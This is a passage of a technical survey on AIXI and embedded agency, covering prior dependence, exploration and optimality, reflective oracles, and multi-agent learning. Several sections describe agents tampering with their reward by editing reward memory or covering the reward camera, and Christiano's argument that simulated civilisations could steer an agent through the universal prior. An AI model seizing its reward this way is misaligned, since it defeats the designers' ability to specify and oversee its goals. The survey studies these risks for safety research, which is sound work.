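The result narrows the gap between the two groups but does not close it. A glider that hits the automaton has to arrive through the input cells, so it counts as an input, and the wreckage counts as the automaton's new internal state. The interface still exists after the collision, but the assumption that the agent will keep choosing well no longer holds. The anvil argument is more an objection to that assumption than to the existence of two channels.

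Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable given its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its score, and that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best possible score. In their experiments, deep networks with the usual nonlinear units did not sustain interactivity well, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. The need to keep learning comes partly from the goal, which rewards learning itself. An agent with an ordinary task in a stable part of a big world might do well enough with a fixed policy.

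### What follows for safety

Demski and Garrabrant think dualism is an approximation that becomes more likely to fail as AI systems get smarter, and that developers who still rely on it when building very powerful systems will be working with the wrong basic concepts. They deliberately claim no closer connection between their research and safety. They don't imagine an AI that causes a disaster because it is bad at counterfactuals, and they compare their work to science rather than engineering. This makes their position hard to refute, but it also makes it hard to say which accident their research would prevent.

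In the MIRI interview, Orseau predicts that advanced AI systems will face huge numbers of attempts to break into and modify them, and says that altering source code is easier than altering a brain. Orseau and Ring add that an agent that doesn't recognise this danger may behave very riskily. The agent might not notice a change to its memory. Orseau reports that when the environment can edit an agent's memory, sometimes no deterministic policy is optimal, whereas AIXI always has an optimal deterministic policy.

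The warning about reward does not depend on embeddedness, since even a fully dualistic agent can use a delusion box. An embedded agent has other ways to reach the same end, such as editing the memory location where its reward is stored.

The theorists who treat the boundary as a choice of description say much less about safety. Hamidi and Deacon observe that interest in alignment has drawn attention to the question of what an agent is, but neither Jiang nor Abel and colleagues make safety claims. Their results still affect how others should state such claims. A guarantee that a system is close to optimal needs to specify the boundary it assumes. A rule that applies only to "agents" needs a test for agency, and two reasonable observers could apply different tests to the same software, even though the damage it does is the same under either. If Lewandowski and colleagues are right that capable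 agents have to keep learning, a system tested for safety before release will later change.

### The case for keeping the idealisation

Hutter describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. On that reading, AIXI's lack of a body is no more an objection than a geometric line's lack of width. According to Wyeth, Hutter has also long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on its own head. People believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they still mostly avoided such injuries. Critics answer that pain teaches people to avoid injury whatever they believe about the soul. A designer could give AIXI something similar by lowering its reward whenever its body is at risk.

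*Embedded Agency* accepts part of this defence. It sides with the theorist who studies a model that nobody could run, against the programmer who complains that the model is too slow. But it objects that AIXI succeeds by having a hypothesis for every possible world and updating perfectly. Emmy faces problems that AIXI never has to solve, so a version of this method that needs less computation would not be enough for her.

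Orseau considers the traditional framework's idealisation safe as long as the agent's processor is effectively unbreakable and nothing outside can alter how it works. A chess program on a well-protected server meets these conditions, but an agent with permission to edit its own code does not.

Wyeth thinks critics overstate AIXI's philosophical problems and favors building a theory of embedded agents by modifying AIXI. One reason is that starting elsewhere is hard. When Wyeth and Hutter used a single universal prior to predict both actions and percepts, they found it difficult to prove much, and they take this to justify Hutter's original decision to give the environment its own prior. They think more highly of a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, but it still has unlimited computing power, so they cannot say how it would respond to a chance to improve itself.

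## Does the theory's optimality survive the choice of prior and the cost of exploring?

Cohen's warning about reward and Wyeth's plan for a theory of embedded agents both use AIXI as a model of how the best possible agent would behave. But AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior, which depends on the universal machine used to measure program length. If another machine gives an AIXI that behaves quite differently, then claims about what "an optimal agent" would do depend partly on the choice of machine.

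The choice of prior hardly matters for prediction, because changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior adds at most a constant number of mistakes to Solomonoff's method. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent may never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't take.

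### The indifference prior

One of Leike and Hutter's constructions concerns an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions, 0 and 1. They start from an ordinary universal machine $U$ and build a new one, $U'$, which treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask $s$. Where the mask has a 0, the rest of the program receives the agent's real action. Where it has a 1, the program receives the opposite action:

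$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t})=U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t}).$$

All the masks are equally long, so they have equal weight. Whatever the agent does at a given step, half the weight lies on masks that pass its action on and half on masks that reverse it. Learning doesn't help, because each step uses a separate bit of the mask and the earlier bits give no information about the later ones. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and counts as optimal, so AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

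This machine is very odd, because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and its builder has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the agent lived longer on the same machine, its actions would matter again. The indifference prior rules out any theorem that AIXI behaves well on every machine, but gives little reason to worry about a machine that somebody would actually choose.

### The dogmatic prior

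The other construction is harder to dismiss. Take any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute, good or bad. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight through $\xi$. After rescaling, the agent gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 0.9 when $\varepsilon=1/9$.

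Suppose that $\pi$ is to press the left button for ever, and that the agent expects this to be worth 0.2.

| | If departing brings zero reward (0.9) | If the ordinary mixture is right (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Try the right button | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.1 |

The agent keeps pressing left. It also never finds out whether its fear was justified, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything that happens while it follows the policy. After any such history $h$, Bayes' rule gives

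$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{0.9\,\xi(h)}{0.9\,\xi(h)+0.1\,\xi(h)}=0.9.$$

If the right button in fact gives a reward of 1 every time, the agent misses out on 0.8 per step by pressing the left one. After a million presses, it is still as sure as it was at the start that the right button leads to disaster. Trying the right button can become worthwhile only if the left button starts to look worth less than 0.1, when the agent has little to lose.

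The same trick can keep an agent in any loop that yields some reward. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI must predict a sequence of bits but sticks to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. They note an exception for ergodic MDPs when the agent's horizon grows without limit. If the agent considers only these worlds, where it can recover from every mistake, it can't believe in a permanent punishment.

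A dogmatic prior could also stop AIXI from tampering with its reward. Let $\pi$ be a policy that does the task and never touches the camera. An AIXI with the prior above, earning 0.7 per step, would leave the camera alone as long as the rewards kept coming. The definition of AIXI therefore doesn't imply that it would seize its reward, and Cohen's argument needs the assumption that the agent has no overwhelming bias against the proximal model. This helps designers little, because they would have to specify the whole policy in advance, and anyone with a program for a good and safe policy could just run it.

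### What becomes of the score

The Legg-Hutter scales of different universal machines can differ almost completely. Suppose that AIXI, built on the usual machine, begins by pressing left. In one environment, the reward is 0 forever after if the first press is left and 1 forever after if it is right. If another universal machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, then on that machine's scale AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that always presses right scores at least 0.999.

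Another approach is to keep the scale and change the agent. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score on another machine's scale arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine's scale.

Even on a fixed scale, an agent can score high without any particular mechanism. Under a discount of 0.99, an agent could take AIXI's actions from a lookup table covering every history of up to 459 steps, then behave arbitrarily, and still score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be enormous but finite.

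Pareto optimality does not depend on the choice of universal machine, but it cannot help us choose between policies because every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that a rival policy does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ does better than the rival there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, since its program only has to store one history and one action.

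Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. They deliberately built extreme counterexamples. Two machines that weren't designed to produce such results might rank familiar agents in much the same order, but no theorem guarantees this.

### The search for a natural machine

Theorists can't easily avoid the bad machines by choosing a "natural" one, because it is hard to define "natural" without already having a preferred machine.

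In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to assign weights to computers without first choosing a reference machine. He considered a random process in which computers keep emulating one another. If unnatural computers are hard for others to emulate, the process should rarely reach them, and a stationary distribution, if one existed, would supply the weights. Müller proved that the set of all computers has no such distribution. He also found a physical interpretation of this failure, which suggests to him that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller set of computers might reduce the dependence, but someone would have to choose the set.

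A more modest idea is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with a short additional program. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because the extra program there is as long as the agent's lifetime. It works less well against dogmatic priors. The dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=1/9$ needs at most 4 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. For the reference machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe the reference machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, which takes few bits if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter point out that the choice of reference machine also remains open.

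### A prior relative to what one already knows

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give up the search for absolute simplicity. They start from the fact that no method can learn without some initial bias. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends every number to itself, including 0. But the function that takes $x$ to the remainder when $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ is divided by 19 fits the same three observations and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equally many give each possible value for 0. Past success with simple guesses can't justify the next one, because extending that success to new problems is itself a prediction of this kind.

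They propose to favour hypotheses that are accessible, meaning that a short program can reach them from the information already available. The full text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Formally, the universal computer gets an extra tape $q$ that holds all the background information, and Solomonoff's predictor $M^q$ weights programs by their length when they can consult that tape. Ebtekar and colleagues call the combination of computer and tape an information vantage point. The tape can also hold a description of a more suitable computer, so the choice of the original one matters much less.

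Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with the predictor $\mu_p$ that runs on a program $p$. The log loss $L$ adds up a penalty at each step, which is larger the less probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. For any data $x$,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;I^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ doesn't, and $c$ depends only on the original computer. A rival can therefore beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only if its program already contains part of the answer. The theorem allows $p$ to be very long, provided that the extra length has nothing to do with the data.

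This is a good defence of the prior for prediction, but it doesn't apply to the dogmatic agent. While the agent follows its policy, the dogmatic prior and the ordinary one make identical predictions. Even if the agent left the policy and the ordinary prior turned out to be right, the dogmatic prior's total prediction loss would exceed the ordinary prior's by at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The constant $c$ absorbs a loss that small, even though the agent following its policy loses 0.8 in reward at every step. Extending the defence to agents would require a bound on the reward an agent loses by never trying some actions.

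### Why AIXI stops exploring

An agent could avoid depending on its prior by exploring enough to correct it. AIXI doesn't always do so, even when its prior wasn't chosen to make it fail. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this change never happening, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to it happening at step $i$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

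At step 0, action 1 pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once is worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent explores. Suppose it later tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. It now gives a probability of 102/103 to the date never coming. Another test is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

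so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent misses it for good. The same arithmetic rules out further tests after a failure at any step from 8 onwards.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would at least come to act optimally on average over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't, because in some environments it stops exploring too soon. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, then asked whether any agent could do better, and separated two standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best possible value and its own shrinks to zero:

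$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to0.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. Under this standard, it can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps with such mistakes shrinks to zero.

No deterministic agent meets the strong standard under any computable discount. Lattimore and Hutter's proof needs only two actions, up and down.

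1. In one world, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0. An agent that meets the standard must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches. With a discount of 0.99, "long" means 29 steps, which carry just over a quarter of the agent's remaining weight.
2. Let $T$ be a time after which the agent never again makes such a stretch. A second world is the same until $T$, but from then on a full stretch of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down.
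3. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way and never unlocks anything. It earns at most 1/2, while a patient agent could get at least 3/4.

The gap in the second world stays at 1/4 or more. Kim and Lee note that the result therefore also rules out deterministic agents, including AIXI, for any permanent tolerance below 1/4.

### Exploring at random

The proof works because a deterministic agent has a definite last stretch of exploration. Random exploration has no such definite end. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that usually acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits its history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it begins a burst of random actions lasting about $\log n$ steps. Under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

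This too depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Under the discount $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, an agent at step 1,000 places half its remaining weight after step 2,000. To rule out a delayed reward large enough to matter, the agent would need tests as long as its whole life so far, and it would forgo too much reward during them to meet even the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent meets that standard under this discount.

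Thompson sampling, proposed by William Thompson in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, is a simpler way to explore. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to general environments. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. The probability of the true environment never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what its best policy leads to. When the agent draws an environment that predicts better results than the true one would give, it tests that prediction by following the policy, and the results refute it.

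Suppose the dogmatic agent has only two hypotheses. The first, with probability 0.9, is that switching away from the left button brings zero reward forever. The second is that the right button gives a reward every time. AIXI never presses right, but Thompson sampling draws the second hypothesis one time in ten and then immediately presses right.

Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected gap shrinks to zero, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean. The agent falls short of the strong standard because it can keep making bad mistakes forever, though with decreasing probability. In their counterexample, it repeatedly sets off down a path that might have opened since it last looked. Because it commits to each draw for a whole horizon, it continues even when turning back would be the best move in the true environment.

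Exploration of this kind can sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent takes the safe option and gets a total of 1 less than the best choice would give. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others before it finds the one that gives 1, and gets about 500 less.

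For some years nobody knew whether an agent that randomized its actions could meet the strong standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that one can, using an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). The more Inq expects an exploratory action to reduce its uncertainty about its environment, the more likely it is to explore. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so exploration gradually dies out. The guarantee requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides.

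### The cost of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality, like AIQI's guarantee, still counts an agent as optimal after it gets stuck in hell. Regret is a stricter measure: the total reward an agent has missed compared with following the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that under Thompson sampling the average regret per step falls to zero, provided the agent can recover from its mistakes and has a suitable discount. In environments with traps, regret can grow in proportion to time.

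The two-button example shows the problem if we now suppose that the fearful hypothesis is true, so that leaving the left button brings zero reward for ever. AIXI never presses the right button, but Thompson sampling with the same beliefs draws the hopeful hypothesis with probability 0.1 each time. The chance that it has not yet pressed the right button after $n$ draws is therefore $0.9^n$, which is below 10 per cent after 22 draws.

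Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that no agent can be both strongly asymptotically optimal and cautious. Let $E$ be any event that a history can contain, such as the agent's destruction. Call $E$ accessible if recognisable situations keep arising in which some fixed plan of $k$ steps would cause it with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Assume also that the world offers no way to get rewards that stay near the maximum for ever (no "heaven"). Then, with probability one, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes $E$ or reaches a point after which $E$ is no longer accessible.

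The main step is a lemma that such an agent tries everything. Suppose it has carried out a certain plan exactly 50 times and never does so again. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the 51st attempt, then gives maximum reward forever. The agent's experience can't rule that environment out, and the agent has to make the 51st attempt to be optimal there. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

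The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person can do themselves serious harm with an ordinary pen, and anyone without access to such things has lost a great deal of freedom. The label doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The theorem is therefore a warning about agents with wide powers in a world where danger remains accessible. Nearly the same two outcomes are possible for a weakly optimal agent, except that in the second, dangerous opportunities may still arise, but too rarely to make up a fixed share of its time. The asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything even if the world does contain a heaven. AIQI acts at random at a fixed rate, so it will also eventually carry out every short plan that remains available to it.

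The event in the theorem need not harm the agent. It could be the agent holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera that reads the reward, which was Cohen's test of where reward comes from. AIXI runs that test only if its prior makes the information seem valuable enough to justify it. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually runs it whatever its prior, unless it loses the opportunity.

Cohen and colleagues regard AIXI's caution as reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, he didn't jump. They conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal from asymptotic optimality, and they offer an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from this, the more often it defers. In the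 long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. When tested with a weak mentor in a simple environment where mistakes could be permanent, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it isn't guaranteed to find a strategy that the mentor never shows it, and it explores only as safely as the mentor does.

### Reasoners inside the prior

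To get a dogmatic prior, someone has to choose the universal Turing machine that produces it. But in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal prior might serve somebody's purposes, because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings.

1. A short program can specify the laws and starting state of an entire universe. The prior sets no limit on running time, so some of these universes will produce civilisations.
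2. To count as a hypothesis about an agent's data, the program must also specify where in that universe to read off its output. Inhabitants can look for places that are easy to specify and control what appears there.
3. Some civilisations may realise that agents elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior, and may want to influence those decisions.
4. They work out what such an agent will observe and write it down correctly for as long as necessary. At a decisive moment they write a false prediction that leads the agent to do what they want.

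Such a program may get more weight than the straightforward one, even though it predicts a camera's images in a roundabout way. The straightforward program has to contain the laws of our universe and the camera's address among all the data streams here, while the civilisation can concentrate on the streams where something important is at stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both sets of laws take equally many bits and that the camera's address takes 200. The civilisation's output location takes 40 bits, and dividing its efforts among $2^{60}$ streams worth influencing adds the equivalent of 60 more. Its hypothesis is then effectively 100 bits shorter and gets about $10^{30}$ times the weight. If the output location took 180 bits instead, the straightforward program would effectively be 40 bits shorter.

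The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the decisive moment, so past observations can't distinguish them. Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule out the attack either. If the straightforward program is 700 bits long, the bound allows almost 1,000 wrong predictions, and they could all come when they do the most damage.

One objection is that civilisations with different aims would compete to influence the same decisions. This makes it less likely that any one of them succeeds, but it doesn't make the agent's predictions correct. Another objection, which seems the strongest for real systems, is that nobody inside a computable universe can compute the universal prior or run an agent that uses it exactly. The civilisation would have to guess which hypotheses have high weight, and the agents it could hope to influence would be using approximations. A practical approximation limits running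 time, and simulating a universe until it produces a civilisation takes an enormous amount of time.

The straightforward program would also have to simulate a universe, however, so a time limit would push a learner towards cruder hypotheses than either.

Background information also changes the comparison. If the agent's prior is conditioned on information that includes the location of its camera, the straightforward program no longer needs 200 bits to specify the address. The civilisation's program can use the same information to save its 60 bits, but it still needs 40 to specify its output location. In the illustration, the straightforward program goes from 100 bits longer than the civilisation's to about 40 bits shorter. Nobody can compute the real lengths, so Christiano's argument shows only that outside reasoners might dominate the universal prior.

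## Can the theory include the agent itself?

Christiano argues that the universal prior includes programs that simulate civilisations, but none of these civilisations can contain an AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's actions. AIXI can learn about a world of computable creatures, however clever they are, but none of its hypotheses exactly describes a world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

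This undermines the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth. The theorem requires a grain of truth: the prior must give positive weight to the process that generates the history. Two AIXIs playing against each other don't meet this condition, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other. Several researchers have tried to repair the theory by expanding the set of hypotheses to include the agents that use it.

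### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists ran into this difficulty first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, each starting with a prior over the others' strategies. They proved that if each prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. This condition is hard to satisfy because a player's best strategy depends on their prior, so the prior has to cover strategies that are themselves best responses to such priors.

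Some small classes of strategies have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The strategies in the class cooperate until a set round or until the opponent defects, and then defect for good, except that one strategy has no set round and defects only after the opponent does. A Bayesian player who expects an opponent of this kind cooperates until the opponent's set round seems close and then defects for good, which is also a strategy in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

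Adding the missing strategy to the class can leave another one missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens with two players. Once player 2 gives weight to player 1's best strategy, player 2's own best strategy may change. Player 1 then has to allow for the new one, which may change player 1's best strategy again. A solution needs a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other player uses. Impossibility theorems suggested that a rich class of this kind might not exist, and researchers took 22 years to find one.

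### An oracle that can toss a coin

A player could try to predict an opponent by running the opponent's program. If both do this, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, without end, and neither ever moves. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed avoiding this with a reflective oracle, which programs can consult about one another's output without running one another.

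1. A query names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $T$ may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle.
2. If the probability of a 1 is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
3. If the probability of a 0 is greater than $1-p$, it answers no.
4. In every other case it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

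Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.7, and either answer is allowed in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version, in which the oracle answers yes below a single cut-off in that range, say 0.6, and no above it. The cut-off then serves as the probability of a 1, which leaves 0.4 for a 0, so the oracle has in effect divided the semimeasure loss of 0.2 between the two outputs.

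Random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about itself, with $p=1/2$, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, which equals $p$, so the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle has to answer this program's query yes with probability one half.

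The same freedom limits what can be computed with the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide in general whether other programs halt. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, each rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs for $k$ steps to check the table for contradictions. It then extends the table to one more query, and backtracks if no extension works. With only ten queries, there are already about $10^{30}$ possible tables.

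An agent can use the oracle to choose an action. Suppose the left button is worth 0.7 and the right button 0.4. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1\bigr)=0.65$$

and queries whether this is more than one half. The answer is yes, so it presses left. If the two values were equal, the oracle could give any answer, but either button would then be a best choice. This removes the problem with ties that stood in the way of computing AIXI's actions.

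The class of hypotheses now includes the agents that use it, because the Bayesian mixture over all programs with access to the oracle is itself such a program, and so is an optimal policy for that mixture. A computable game played by several of these agents is therefore one of the worlds that each of them considers possible.

### What Bayesian players learn about one another

If the players know the game, this is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Leike and colleagues said so in 2016 but did not construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues construct it and give a proof. They also correct the earlier claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. In any computable repeated game, their players eventually behave almost as they would in some near-equilibrium, where each gets within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result against the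 others.

Such players can learn to act at random. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random. A Bayesian player always has some deterministic best strategy, but that strategy may lie outside the class. When two actions look equally good, a player in the class consults the oracle, whose answer may be random.

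The result fails if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give each player of matching pennies a dogmatic prior built around a fixed policy. The player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but their priors make deviating seem too risky. Both priors contain a grain of truth, so the failure comes from a lack of exploration.

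Players who use Thompson sampling do explore. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, known or unknown, the probability that such a player plays close to a best response approaches one. The players may still respond badly in situations that never arise, and exploring exposes them to the dangers that Cohen and colleagues describe.

In all these results, the players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ wherever the rules leave the answer open. Choosing one in effect settles in advance which of many consistent sets of mutual expectations the players will share. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally only to the extent that it is natural to supply a common oracle. A common oracle is a large assumption for agents whose designers have never met.

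### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective oracles let an agent form beliefs about other agents as powerful as itself, but the agent can still treat its own actions as coming from outside the world. A more direct way to include the agent is to have it predict its actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI does this by applying Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as if one program had produced all of it. It then plans as AIXI does.

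Under joint AIXI's prior, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts their results poorly. Suppose the reward always equals the agent's action, which is either 0 or 1. Hypothesis A gives each action a probability of 0.5 and predicts with certainty that the reward will match the action. Hypothesis B predicts every action correctly but gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.6.

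| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of the reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Factor per step in joint AIXI | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Factor per step in AIXI | 1 | 0.6 |

If these were the only candidates and began with equal weight, joint AIXI would favour B by about 9,000 to 1 after 50 steps. AIXI, which takes the actions as given, would favour A by more than 100 billion to 1.

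The full prior usually avoids this problem. If some program can generate the actions, another can generate them and also apply the copying rule, and it will come to outweigh both A and B. The problem can therefore arise only when no program can compute the sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that it does arise for some such sequence. On that sequence, the probability the joint prior gives to the reward copying the action never becomes reliably high, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture always keeps the probability of the whole run above a fixed positive number.

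Semimeasure loss also matters here. If the agent rescales its predictions at every step, as Solomonoff did, it learns the copying rule after all. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, the probability the agent assigns to the correct next percept approaches one in every deterministic computable world that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. They doubt that the result extends to worlds with randomness, but leave the question open.

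Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter had little alternative, because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its prior, so its real actions don't come from the distribution it uses to predict them. The negative theorem may therefore describe a history that joint AIXI would never produce. The positive theorem covers the agent's real actions, but it must also hold for every other action sequence, which makes it hard to prove anything about noisy worlds or the speed of learning. Neither theorem establishes whether joint AIXI would act well.

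Wyeth and Hutter prefer an agent whose prior covers all programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent's own policy can then be one of its hypotheses, so we don't have to treat its actions as an adversary's. This agent is limit computable, while exact AIXI may be harder to compute, so enlarging the set of hypotheses has made the ideal agent easier to approximate. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to a Self-AIXI-style agent and show that it can hold consistent beliefs about itself.

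### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single prior for actions and percepts, but they ask what follows when several such agents meet. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability to the agent's next action as well as to the next percept, and it may contain other agents. An embedded Bayesian agent updates on both. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the weight of each universe becomes

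$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=\frac{w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda'\mid h)\,\lambda'(a\mid h)} .$$

In the two-button example, the probability of the agent's own choice cancelled, but here it need not. If the agent acts in a way that one universe predicted and another didn't, the first gains weight, and the agent's forecast of the rest of the world changes too.

This is useful when other agents resemble the one making the forecast. Two AI systems may run on the same base model, and two organisms may share genes. Agents may also independently find similar solutions to the same task. In these cases, one agent's actions are evidence of what the other will do.

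Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours such resemblance. They prove that under Solomonoff's prior, beliefs about oneself and the environment are never fully independent. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents of this size take about 2,000 bits, but a pair of copies takes little more than 1,000, so the prior gives the copies roughly $2^{1000}$ times the weight. This factor compares a copy with one particular unrelated agent, but a great many unrelated agents are possible. Before any evidence, the total probability of facing a copy still depends on the choice of universal machine.

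An agent with such beliefs can choose its action in two ways. Under evidential decision theory, it judges each action by the forecast it would make after updating on that action, so it picks the action that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, it keeps its beliefs about the universe fixed while it compares actions, and counts only what each action would cause. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They add that it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an intervention.

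### The twin prisoner's dilemma

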